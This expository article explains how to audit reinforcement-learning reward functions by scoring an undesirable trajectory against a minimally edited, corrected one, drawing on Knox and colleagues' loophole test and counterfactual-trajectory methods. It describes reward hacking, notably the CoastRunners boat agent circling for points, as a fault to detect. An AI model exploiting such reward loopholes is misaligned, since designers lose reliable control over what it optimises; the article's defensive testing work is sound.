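# Testing reward functions by comparing undesirable behaviour with a minimally corrected version

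## What the test asks of a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The reward is a number calculated by a reward function, which people either write by hand or train on human judgements. When the reward function is wrong, training still runs smoothly, and the agent gets better at earning reward but not at the job its designers intended.

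One way to look for such mistakes without training an agent is to take a record of unwanted behaviour, change it as little as possible to remove the unwanted part, and add up the reward in both versions. If the worse version earns more reward, the reward function probably has a fault that a learner could exploit. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed this check for the hand-written rewards of self-driving cars. Researchers now use similar checks on other systems. For instance, *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) audits the rewards of search agents with exact edits before training begins.

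### Rewards, returns and policies

An agent acts in steps. At step t it is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and lands in a new state sₜ₊₁, and the reward function R turns these three things into a number. For a car, the state might hold its position, its speed and the traffic around it, and the action might be a turn of the wheel. The record of a whole run, states and actions in order, is a trajectory, usually written τ. The sum of the rewards along it is the return:

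G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Some tasks discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Knox and colleagues don't use discounting for car journeys, which have a definite end, and the sums below omit it too. Utility theorists call the return "utility", as do Knox and colleagues. Control engineers minimise costs instead, so the test also works on a cost function if the inequality is reversed.

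A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives every action a probability in each state. The starting state and the world's response are random, and often the policy's choice of action is too, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. Training therefore aims to maximize the average, or expected, return J(π) = E[G(τ)]. Nobody can observe J directly, but the mean return over a sample of runs is an unbiased estimate of it.

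In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives an example in which a safe arrival has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is higher than the return for staying parked, but most people would not ride in that car. Knox counts this as a fault in the reward function, even though it ranks the three individual drives correctly. A test that compares only two trajectories cannot detect the fault.

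### When the reward is wrong

A reward function is misspecified when what it ranks higher differs from what its designers, or other people with a stake in the task, want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

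DeepMind (2020) traced the fault to the points for targets. These points are a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make learning easier. Going in circles was the best policy once they were included in the total, so the agent had optimised correctly. Knox and colleagues therefore object to the usual terms for such cases, "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", which they think blame the agent. They prefer "loophole", meaning unwanted behaviour that the reward function rewards.

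A burning boat is hard to overlook, but other loopholes only limit performance that is otherwise fairly good. Knox and colleagues mention a racing agent whose reward included a term for keeping to the centre of the track. It raced, but never on the best line. An observer might easily blame the learning algorithm or too little training for the shortfall.

### The test

According to Knox and colleagues, designers commonly notice some bad behaviour and then reflect on whether the reward encourages it. They suggest replacing this reflection with a calculation that compares the estimated return of the observed trajectory with that of the same trajectory, minimally modified to remove the unwanted behaviour. They write that "if the less desirable trajectory receives more utility, then a loophole likely exists". The journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues,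 2023), keeps this wording. It includes the search for loopholes among five checks whose failure means that the reward function has a problem, and treats failure of three further checks only as a warning.

The margin is the return of the undesirable version minus the return of the corrected version. A positive margin is called a score inversion.

The grid world in Knox's slides is small enough to work through by hand. An agent moves one cell at a time and should reach a goal cell in as little time as possible. Suppose that the goal lies four cells from the start, and that on its way the agent takes one pointless step back and then has to make up the lost ground. It needs six steps, five of them towards the goal. The corrected version leaves out the step back and the step that undoes it, and takes four. Knox offers three candidate reward functions for this task, and they give the following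 returns:

| Reward for each step | With the step back | Corrected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 always | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| +1 towards the goal, 0 otherwise | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| 0 towards the goal, −1 otherwise | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the middle row shows an inversion. Its function rewards each step towards the goal, so an agent can keep increasing its return by retreating and approaching again. Ten pointless steps back would raise the margin to +10, and without a time limit the agent would never have a reason to arrive. Knox recommends the function in the top row because its return is the negative of the time taken. The function in the bottom row also passes on this pair, but a negative margin shows only that a reward function does not favour one undesirable behaviour in one trajectory. Knox has doubts about this function because somebody may move the goal, or the designer may have been mistaken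 about which steps lead there.

OpenAI's figure of 20 percent for the boat compares the agent with human players, whose runs differed from the agent's in many ways besides the circling, so it is not quite a result of this test. To isolate the circling, one would keep the agent's run up to the lagoon and then have the boat continue along the course. OpenAI reports that the circling earned more than any normal completion of the course could, so the corrected run would score lower, which would be an inversion.

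### A special case of a broader check

The test belongs to a family. Knox and colleagues also describe a more general check, which compares the order in which a reward function ranks trajectories with the order in which people rank them. With ≺ for "is worse than", it requires that

τ_A ≺ τ_B exactly when G(τ_A) < G(τ_B)

A single pair that breaks the rule shows that the reward function is flawed. It doesn't show how serious the flaw is, although it is a bad sign if people strongly prefer one behaviour in the pair. In a simple example from Knox's slides, a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for then crashing, for a total of +3, while a car that stays parked earns 0. Almost everyone would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision, but seven of the nine published driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues could check in this way ranked the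 crash higher.

Let τ_A be the trajectory with the unwanted behaviour and τ_B its corrected version. People consider τ_A worse, so its return should be lower. A score inversion, where τ_A's return is higher, violates the ordering rule. Strictly speaking, a tie violates the rule too, but it gives the learner no incentive to misbehave. Knox and colleagues note that their loophole test can be seen as a way to find two trajectories on which to run the ordering check.

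The test provides a way to find pairs of runs that people can easily rank. Even a small task has an enormous number of possible pairs, and in most of them the two runs differ in so many respects that people would struggle to rank them. In this test, one run is observed and the other is an edited version of it. Ranking them takes almost no effort, because the edit was made to improve the run.

The small edit also helps to locate the cause. The crash and the parked car have nothing in common after the first moment. The sum of +3 against 0 proves that the order is wrong, but the culprit might be a collision penalty that is too small or a payment for progress that is too large. In a minimally corrected pair, most steps are the same in both versions. If there is no discounting and each reward depends only on its own step, the shared steps cancel:

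margin = (rewards in the removed part) − (rewards in whatever replaces it)

In the grid world, the correction removes one step back, worth 0, and one step forward, worth +1, and adds nothing in their place. The +1 margin in the table therefore comes from the reward for approaching the goal.

Comparing a behaviour with its corrected version also prevents false alarms from potential-based shaping when runs are endless. Designers often add this kind of shaping reward, which is considered harmless in theory. Each step earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are the states before and after the step and Φ is any function of the state. Over an endless run, these extras cancel one another until only −Φ of the starting state remains. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that in this setting such shaping preserves the ranking of all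 distributions over trajectories if and only if they share the same distribution of starting states. A corrected version meets this condition because it starts where the original started. For runs that end, the last states must also contribute equally.

### What the test needs

The tester needs either the reward formula and a record detailed enough to fill it in, or a scoring program that accepts an edited trajectory. The test also requires a judgement about which version is better, but not by how much. This helps because people are often quite good at saying which of two trajectories they prefer, even though they are poor at giving trajectories consistent numerical values.

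The test doesn't require a complete statement of what the designers want, called a "true reward". Several published measures of reward quality do require one, because they compute the distance between the proposed reward function and a correct one. Muslimani and colleagues observe that these measures are therefore hard to use during design, because someone who had the correct reward function would usually not need to design another.

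The calculation also requires no training run, which is its biggest departure from ordinary practice. In a survey of 24 reinforcement-learning experts that Knox reports, 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, training an agent, looking at what it did, adjusting the reward and training again. Each round takes computing time, and the reward may end up fitted to one learning algorithm or one version of the task. When a trained agent misbehaves, it is also impossible to tell from the behaviour alone whether the reward was wrong or the training fell short. Comparing returns tests only the reward function. Knox and colleagues do start from an observed trajectory, which will often come from an already trained agent, but a run by a human driver or a script would work equally well.

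It is less certain how much such comparisons help in practice. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked eleven practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. The participants watched 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had picked the better landing, and after every change of weights they saw both returns for every pair. Six of them also saw a number between −1 and 1 that summarised how well the returns agreed with the expert. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards reached the landing pad in 63 percent of runs, compared with 20 percent for the five who saw only the returns. The groups are very small, but the gap suggests that paired returns are hard to use without a summary. The clips came from agents trained on different rewards and were not edits of one another, so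 when the returns ranked a pair differently from the expert, participants could tell that some weight was off but had little indication of which. Even with the summary, participants changed their weights 44 times on average.

In order, then, the work goes like this:

1. Choose a behaviour that nobody wants, and a trajectory that contains it.
2. Correct the trajectory with the smallest change that removes the behaviour and leaves a run that could really happen.
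3. Score both versions with the same reward function, the same discount factor and the same rule for when a run ends.
4. Read the margin. If it is positive, look at the changed steps to see which part of the reward produced it.
5. Repeat with other trajectories and other behaviours, since a single pair may be a fluke of one situation.
6. Validate the procedure on reward functions whose faults are already known, and on negative controls, pairs in which a sound test should find nothing wrong.

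## Choosing the behaviour and making the smallest correction

A tester starts with an undesirable behaviour and a run in which it happens. Most such runs come from designers training a policy, watching it and noticing a pattern they dislike. Training favours behaviour that earns high reward, so if a bad habit remains afterwards, the reward function may well encourage it. But Knox and colleagues point out that a loophole that reduces performance only slightly is hard to spot by watching. And if the agent never learned a behaviour, there is no run of it to examine.

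Human interventions are another source of undesirable behaviour. When a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, the log marks the moment a person objected. California requires reports of the miles driven per "disengagement", which is when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes control. This rate is of little use here because it doesn't account for how difficult the situation was or how bad an outcome the driver averted. The log is more useful, but after the takeover it records a person driving, so the tester has to simulate what the car would have done to get the undesirable half of the pair. Some drivers also step in earlier than others, so a takeover alone doesn't prove that the car was at fault.

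A tester can also invent a run. Knox and colleagues compared an imagined crash with an imagined parked car, and the reward formulas were enough to estimate both returns. To decide what to imagine, a tester can read the reward function term by term. Of the 19 publications on driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 had reward functions that rewarded or penalised some habit that usually goes with good driving, such as overtaking or steering straight. One of them penalised lane changes. To test that penalty, a tester could imagine a car that stays in its lane beside a pedestrian who is moving unpredictably, then correct the drive by moving the car one lane over. The penalty applies only to the better drive, so the pair will show an inversion unless another term outweighs it.

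Whatever the source, the description of the behaviour should be precise enough for someone else to check whether a run contains it. For example, "moves away from the goal and then back" is precise enough, but "drives badly" is too vague.

### What counts as the smallest change

The simplest measure counts changed actions. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best alternative to an observed sequence of actions that differs from it in at most k places:

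Σ 1[aₜ ≠ a′ₜ] ≤ k

The bracket is 1 if the two actions at step t differ and 0 if they are the same. This suits problems with few possible actions, such as a physician choosing among several treatments. In the grid world from the previous section, suppose the agent moves forward twice, back once and forward three times. The correction changes only the third action, to "forward", and the agent reaches the goal two steps early.

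The count compares the runs step by step, so it can overstate the difference between runs of different lengths. In a maze, removing two wasted steps makes every later turn happen two steps earlier, and the count may be large even though the route is otherwise the same. In such cases, it is better to count inserted and deleted actions, as when comparing two drafts of a text.

If actions are quantities, such as a steering angle or a dose of insulin, almost all of them may differ a little and counting tells the tester nothing. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, use a distance instead:

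D(τ, τ′) = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

Here δ is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. The formula measures each change relative to the original action, so raising a dose from 1 unit to 2 counts about as much as raising it from 10 to 20. When the original action is close to zero and δ is small, even a slight change produces a very large value. A car on a straight road has a steering angle near zero, so for driving, dividing by the full range of the wheel would make more sense.

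The count and the distance can rank corrections differently. For example, with four actions of size 1 and ignoring δ, raising one action to 3 changes one action and gives a distance of 2, while raising all four to 1.2 changes four actions and gives a distance of 0.8. I expect the count to suit a complaint about one moment and the distance to suit a complaint about a habit throughout the trajectory.

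Neither measure reflects outcomes, and one different turn at the first junction can produce an entirely different drive. The tester must therefore also check how many of the things people care about have changed. For a drive, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside it. Ideally the correction changes only one of these attributes, but this is often impossible because, for example, braking for a pedestrian also takes time. The corrected drive can include the delay caused by braking, but it should keep the same route home.

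The choice of correction also determines what a tester can detect. In the earlier example, the car that crashed earned +3, while a parked car earned 0. The smallest correction has the car stop just short of the obstacle, which avoids the −1 for crashing and earns +4. The margin is then −1, with no inversion. Both comparisons are correct, because the reward function penalises the collision but rewards progress so much that a drive ending in a crash scores higher than no drive. To detect this, the tester needs an alternative that gives up the drive, which is a much larger edit.

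### Keeping the start and the luck the same

Both versions should start in the same state and stay identical until the correction begins. Chance events after that point should match too. If a traffic light turns red in only one version, the margin measures the effect of the light as well as the behaviour. In a simulator, the tester can reuse the random seed, preferably with separate streams of random numbers for traffic, weather and so on. With a single stream, one extra draw shifts all the later ones. Reactions to the agent should be allowed to differ between versions. If another driver braked only because the car cut in, that driver should not brake in the corrected version.

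We can't repeat a real run with the same luck, so we have to infer what the luck was. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, developed a way to do this for medical treatment, to find the patients for whom a learned treatment policy would probably have led to a very different outcome. In their model, the next state is a fixed function of the current state, the action and a noise term that represents luck. They infer which noise values fit what happened, replace the action, and run the function again with those values.

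If an action can lead to several next states, data alone can't tell us which of them would have followed. Oberst and Sontag show this with an example in which an action leads to one of four states:

| Probability of next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose that state 2 occurred. One possible mechanism lays the four probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and draws a number in that range to select the state. Since state 2 occurred, the number fell between 0.25 and 0.5, which would have given state 3 under the alternative action. Another mechanism uses the order 1, 2, 4, 3, and the same number would have given state 4. Both mechanisms produce the probabilities in the table, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the reward function scores states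 3 and 4 differently, the margin depends on an untestable assumption.

Oberst and Sontag's assumption, counterfactual stability, allows the outcome to switch to another state only if the new action multiplies that state's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the state that occurred. In the table, the probability of state 2, which occurred, stays the same, while that of state 3 falls to about 0.83 of its old value and that of state 4 rises to 2.5 times its old value. This rules out a switch to state 3 but allows a switch to state 4.

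Their Gumbel-Max model has this property. It adds an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each state's probability, and the state with the largest sum occurs. The tester can draw many sets of these numbers that fit the observed run and replay the corrected actions with each set. This produces a collection of possible corrected runs, whose returns may differ.

### Editing by hand and branching from a saved state

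The tester can edit a short record by hand, deleting or replacing the offending steps and recalculating the states that follow. Text and logs are easier to edit than physical motion. A language model can rewrite an answer, and *HERALD* makes exact edits to the logs of search agents.

An environment that can return to an earlier state can calculate the consequences itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* with agents that fix reported software problems. The state includes the files, the problem report, the conversation so far and the agent's tool outputs. They call an environment forkable over h steps if any fixed sequence of h actions gives the same distribution of trajectories from a saved and restored state as from the original. If nothing is random, the resulting states must be identical.

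Restoring software exactly takes some work. For each candidate task, Li and colleagues ran the reference solution three times, with different random seeds and the tests in a different order. They kept the task only if the same tests passed every time, which removed 6.8 percent of the candidates from one collection and 9.4 percent from another. They also froze the versions of all downloadable packages and replayed recorded responses from the web. A little randomness remained, such as the order in which some file systems list their contents. A tester of reward functions can check for such noise by restoring the branching point, replaying the original actions and scoring the run again. If the new score differs from the original return, part of the margin is noise.

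Li and colleagues use their branches in training to estimate how much a single action contributed to success, so any plausible alternative action will do. They sample one from the policy, and of 20,000 branches they logged, 12 percent began with an action that was immediately invalid. When testing a reward function, the alternative must remove the unwanted behaviour, and somebody has to check that it does.

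After the branching point, the corrected version needs a way to choose its remaining actions. Replaying the recorded actions stays closest to the original, but they may make no sense in the new state. For example, a car that has moved over one lane may leave the road if it repeats its old steering.

After the correction, the policy can choose the remaining actions. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) forbids the original action at each state along a run, forces a different one and then lets the policy continue. The tester gets an alternative for every step and can see where a different choice would have mattered. However, a policy trained on the suspect reward will tend to resume the unwanted behaviour. If it also picks its actions at random, the two versions will differ for reasons unrelated to the correction. It is often better to have a person or a script steer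 the agent back to its recorded route, then replay the recorded actions from there.

### Searching for a correction automatically

Handwork is slow, and several published methods search for a nearby alternative automatically. Dong and colleagues want the alternative with the smallest distance from the observed run among those with a higher return:

minimise D(τ, τ′) subject to G(τ′) > G(τ)

Because this is hard to solve directly, they instead maximise G(τ′) − λD(τ, τ′), where a larger λ keeps the alternative closer to the original. They train a new policy for this objective with a standard algorithm for continuous actions, subtracting the distance term only at the end of each run. In their main example, the actions are insulin doses for a diabetes patient, and the reward is highest while blood glucose stays in a target range. One recorded hour had a return of 12.8, and an alternative at a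 distance of 1.13 had a return of 13.7. The alternative started from the same state, but the simulator sampled the later states afresh, so the method doesn't hold the randomness fixed.

The objective makes sense for someone who trusts the reward function and wants to know how the treatment could have gone better. It is circular as a test of the reward function, because the condition G(τ′) > G(τ) guarantees that the alternative outscores the original. The margin is therefore always negative, and an inversion can never appear. The search may also make the behaviour worse. In the grid world with +1 for each step towards the goal, the run with the step back outscores the direct route, so a search for a higher return would keep the step back and, if time allowed, add another.

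The test needs a condition that doesn't involve the reward function:

minimise D(τ, τ′) subject to B(τ′) = 0

B counts how often the unwanted behaviour occurs. The corrected run must also still do the job, because a car could otherwise avoid all driving faults by never moving. Dong and colleagues describe a variant of their method that prescribes the action in certain states and searches freely in all others. For instance, it can follow a doctor's rule to inject 0.03 units of insulin whenever glucose falls below 100 mg/dL. A tester could use this variant to prescribe acceptable actions in the states where the misbehaviour usually begins.

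For small problems with discrete states and actions, Tsirtsis and colleagues find the best alternative exactly, by dynamic programming. They work backwards from the last step and calculate h(s, r, c), the highest expected reward over the last r steps from state s if at most c actions may still change. At each step there are two options, and h is the larger of their values:

- keep the recorded action a: R(s, a) + E[h(s′, r − 1, c)]
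- switch to the best other action a′: R(s, a′) + E[h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)]

The expectations use the luck inferred from the observed run with Oberst and Sontag's model. This method also maximises the reward, so it is just as circular for testing that reward, but it is easy to adapt. Setting R to −1 whenever the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, then raising k from zero until h reaches 0 at the start of the run, gives the smallest number of changed actions that removes the behaviour for certain. For behaviour that unfolds over several steps, such as circling, the state has to include enough of the past to recognise it.

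### Wehner and colleagues' counterfactual pairs

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, generate pairs for a closely related purpose. They want to help people to understand a reward function that a program has learned from data. Each of their explanations consists of part of a recorded run, an alternative that starts in the same state but continues with different actions, and the average reward of each. Six criteria determine how good a pair is, and only some of them suit a test of the reward function:

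| Criterion | What it favours | Use in this test |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward, in either direction | None, because it selects pairs by their scores |
| Proximity | States and actions that closely match the original's | Yes |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of difference unlike those of earlier pairs | Yes, without the direction |
| State importance | A starting state in which the policy strongly prefers some actions | Limited, because the policy was trained on the suspect reward |
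| Realisticness | An alternative with a higher average reward than the original | None, because it hides inversions |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | Yes, if they include all the consequences |

Wehner and colleagues measure proximity by matching each state and action in one run with the closest in the other. The distance depends on where the agent is, whether it takes the same action, and how the other objects differ. They measure state importance by the negative entropy of the policy, which is highest when the policy gives nearly all its probability to one action (their printed formula has the opposite sign). They base realisticness on the assumption that a policy trained on a reward function will probably produce runs that score well on it. That is reasonable for explaining the function, but it would steer a tester away from the corrections that score badly.

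They scale each criterion to between 0 and 1 and take a weighted sum. To choose the weights, they suggest trying many random sets and keeping the one whose pairs a particular user finds most informative.

The search itself adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It treats every state of the recorded run as a possible branching point and grows a tree of action sequences from it:

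1. Select a promising partial trajectory that still has untried actions.
2. Extend it by one of those actions.
3. Continue with random actions until the run ends or a random stop occurs, and calculate the quality of the resulting pair.
4. Use this quality to update the estimates for all the partial trajectories that led there.

After ten rounds the program commits to the best action and repeats the process from the next state. It skips actions that the policy gives a probability of 0.003 or less. Once it has tried all the branching points, it keeps the best pair. Wehner and colleagues generated one pair for each of 1,000 runs in a small simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. They then measured how well a neural network could predict rewards after training on the pairs. They also tried a simpler method, called Deviate and Continue, which deviates from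 the recorded run three times and then follows the policy.

To use the tree search for this test, one would drop validity and realisticness and add a heavy penalty for the unwanted behaviour. Both runs should also continue until they reach the goal, whereas the program cuts the original to the same length as the alternative. In the grid world, this cut would hide the fault. With +1 for each step towards the goal, the complete faulty run earns 5 and the direct route earns 4, a margin of +1. Cutting the faulty run to four steps removes its last two steps towards the goal, which leaves it with 3 points and a margin of −1.

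### Correcting a bad run and spoiling a good one

A tester can also insert a fault into a good run. Adding a step back to the direct route through the grid gives the same pair as removing one from the faulty run. But the two methods start from different runs. Corrected pairs contain faults that an agent actually showed, often because they earn reward, so inversions should be common among these pairs. Because people think up the faults in spoiled pairs, those pairs can cover behaviour that no agent has discovered yet, but the share of inversions among them is weak evidence of how often a trained agent will misbehave.

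Wehner and colleagues call a comparison upward if the alternative receives more reward than the original, and downward if it receives less. These labels depend on the reward function, not on what people prefer. When the reward function is faulty, a correction that people prefer may well receive less reward, which makes it a downward comparison.

The direction also matters because edits leave traces, such as an odd pause or an abrupt change of style. If a reward function penalises these traces, the edited version gets a lower return. In a corrected pair, the edited version is the better one, so a harmless reward function may appear faulty. In a spoiled pair, it is the worse one, so a real fault may go unnoticed. Testers can detect this effect with little extra work by making some pairs in each direction for the same behaviour.

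Runs from a well-trained agent carry a similar risk. Clifford and colleagues took the run that their method ranked highest in a simulated lunar landing and found that every alternative earned less. This is expected, because training pushes a policy towards runs where most changes lower the return. The same may be true of a well-trained agent's bad runs, in which case a clumsy correction can produce an inversion even if the undesirable behaviour itself earns nothing.

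### Corrections that go wrong

If the tester changes only the actions and lets the environment calculate the states, every edited run is possible. If the tester edits the states directly, the result may be a run that could never happen. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, deliberately used such "hand-crafted inputs, that may not naturally occur". They trained a neural network to predict the reward in a grid world, where the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. When they removed the goal from the picture, the network's output was close to 1. When they added a second goal and the agent reached one of the two, the output was close to 0. The network had apparently learned to base its prediction on whether any goal was visible.

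The network's rule was plainly wrong but did little harm. Michaud and colleagues trained agents on the learned reward in a world with two goals, and these agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. A wrong score on an artificial input therefore doesn't show that a learner would misbehave. The error would matter if the agent could make the goals disappear. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal block when touched, and the learned reward would send the agent straight to it. Whether an input is impossible therefore depends on where the agent will eventually work.

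An edit can also be inconsistent. In the video game Seaquest, Michaud and colleagues found that their learned reward function responded most consistently to the score on the screen. If a tester removed a successful shot from the images but left the new score in place, the function would probably give the same reward as before, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the shot didn't matter. Testers can catch impossible and inconsistent edits by replaying the edited actions in the environment and comparing the resulting states with the edited record.

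Some corrections change two things at once. Suppose a car crashes halfway through its journey, and the tester corrects this by letting it drive on to its destination. The new version avoids the collision but also makes twice the progress. If it earns more reward, the tester cannot tell how much of the increase comes from avoiding the collision. Comparing the two runs attribute by attribute will reveal the extra change. The tester can then make an intermediate version with only one of the changes, here a car that stops just before the collision, and score all three.

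Sometimes a correction only moves the fault. A racing boat prevented from circling in one lagoon may circle in another, and a car may avoid the vehicle ahead by swerving into the next lane and hitting someone there. This is most likely when the original policy controls the rest of the run, because that policy hasn't changed. Checking only the edited steps will miss the moved fault, so the tester should look for the behaviour in the entire corrected run. New kinds of fault are harder to detect automatically, so somebody has to watch the run to the end to catch them.

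### Confirming that people prefer the correction

The margin is meaningful only if people prefer the corrected version. Knox and colleagues take this preference from a single person or from a procedure that combines the preferences of several stakeholders. They chose the crash and the parked car because they presumed that almost any group would agree on which is better. Agreement is less certain when the corrected behaviour is subtler. For example, passengers may like a faster merge that the drivers behind them resent. The person who made the correction is also a poor judge of whether it improved the run.

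Knox and colleagues don't set out a procedure for collecting these judgements, but a simple one would do. The tester shows both versions to people who had no part in the edit, in random order and without saying which is the original. The tester then asks which they would rather have happen, and allows them to answer that neither is better. Asking separately whether anything else differs between the two may reveal a second change that the tester overlooked. Recording how strong the preference is also helps the tester judge how serious an inversion would be.

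Nobody should see the returns until these answers are in. A judge who knows that the reward function favours one version may look for reasons to prefer it too. The tester may also be tempted to find fault with a pair whose margin is inconvenient, and should therefore fix the rule for discarding pairs, such as a minimum level of agreement, before anyone calculates a margin.

If people prefer the original behaviour to the corrected version, the complaint may have been mistaken. For example, a car that slows down for no apparent reason may have been giving a cyclist room. A rejected correction can still be useful, since Knox and colleagues consider it legitimate to revise a reward function when watching an agent changes the designer's view of good performance. But the pair should not count as a test of the reward function until people agree on which version is worse.

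## Obtaining the two returns

The tester needs a return for each version and can get one in five ways. The most reliable is to run both records through the reward code. The next three are to calculate the return by hand from the written formula, average over simulated runs, or use a learned estimate of what a cut-off run would still have earned. Adding up a reward model's scores is the least reliable, because it is often unclear what a single score means.

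The margin is the difference between the two returns, so an error that affects both versions equally cancels out. Errors that affect one version more than the other distort the margin, and many of them arise because the two runs have different lengths or end in different places.

### Replaying the record through the reward code

The tester feeds every step of both records to the reward function and adds up the results for each record. For example, a car might earn 1 for each waypoint it passes and 10 for reaching the goal, and lose 0.1 for every step. In the undesirable run, it circles for 100 steps and passes a waypoint every 4 steps. In the corrected run, it passes waypoints at steps 4, 8, 12 and 16 and reaches the goal at step 30.

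- circling: 25 × 1 − 100 × 0.1 = 15
- corrected: 4 × 1 + 10 − 30 × 0.1 = 11

The margin is +4, an inversion. The arithmetic is exact, so any error must come from the record or from the code.

Records often lack something that the reward depends on. One of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed compares the car's speed with a target speed, which the simulator sets using its internal data on traffic lights and obstacles. A log of camera images doesn't contain that target. Another reward they reviewed is calculated every 100 milliseconds, but the agent acts only every 400 milliseconds and receives the sum of four values. A log with one reward calculation per action would miss three of the four values.

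The training program may also alter the reward before the learner receives it. Knox warns about clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range. In his example, a function gives −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 makes the collision penalty only as large as the reward for arriving. The tester should therefore record the rewards that the learner receives. Replaying the original run and comparing the result with the rewards logged at the time will reveal most of these problems.

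### The discount factor and the end of the run

Even an exact replay can give the wrong sign if the settings are wrong. The table scores the same two drives in four ways.

| Setting | Circling | Corrected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, 100 steps of circling | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| γ = 0.99 | 9.18 | 8.44 | +0.74 |
| γ = 0.95 | 2.48 | 3.11 | −0.63 |
| No discount, circling stopped at 60 steps | 9 | 11 | −2 |

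The sign changes at a γ between 0.985 and 0.986. Most of the waypoints that only the circling car passes come after step 30, and discounting shrinks their rewards more than it shrinks the goal reward. At γ = 0.95, the car would earn only 2.49 even if it circled forever.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, explains that discounting amounts to assuming that the interaction ends at the next step with probability 1 − γ. This gives a way to judge whether a discount factor makes sense. At γ = 0.95, the car would have a 1 in 20 chance of stopping at every step and would last 20 steps on average, but the goal is 30 steps away. Unless the real car is that unreliable, the third row describes a different task.

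People often choose the discount factor to help training rather than to match the task. According to *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), a thesis on learning algorithms, the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but lowering it makes training with neural networks more stable even when the goal calls for no discounting. Nearly all the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed discount for this sort of reason. One uses a factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, so a collision five seconds ahead counts for about half a percent of its penalty. A margin calculated with the training discount still helps predict what one particular learner will do, but a reward function that passes only at 0.95 will fail if someone raises the discount factor.

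The time limit can hide the fault too. The circling car's return first exceeds the corrected car's at step 76, so a limit of 60 steps conceals the inversion. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats runs that hit a maximum length as segments of full episodes, because they never reached a state that ends the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that most time limits in the driving papers only make training feasible and aren't part of the task. If that is true of this limit, the tester should let the car circle for longer. If the car's battery runs out after 60 steps, the limit is part of the task and the last row is the right one.

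The two runs also end at different times. After reaching the goal, the corrected car earns nothing for the remaining 70 steps, and the comparison includes those steps. A tester who divided each return by the number of steps in its run would get 0.15 for circling and 0.37 for the corrected drive, and would miss the inversion.

For the same reason, adding a constant to every reward can change the result. If each step earns an extra c, the margin changes by c times the difference in length, here 70c. Raising the penalty per step from 0.1 to 0.2 gives returns of 5 and 8, so the inversion disappears. Knox points out that adding a constant is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged only if all possible runs from a given state have the same length. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes the best policies.

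The two returns must use the task's own discount factor, time limit and rule for ending a run. Testers should write these down before calculating any margin, because trying several settings can make the margin positive or negative.

### Shaping rewards and unequal endings

Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step, raises a similar problem. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extras are:

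[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the first state, the last state and the length of the run. Both versions start in the same state, so Φ(s₀) drops out of the margin:

shaped margin = unshaped margin + γ^(T_A) Φ(end of A) − γ^(T_B) Φ(end of B)

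A is the undesirable version and B is the corrected one. The extra terms vanish if both runs finish the task and Φ is zero in every finishing state, but they remain if the tester compares two segments that stop in different places.

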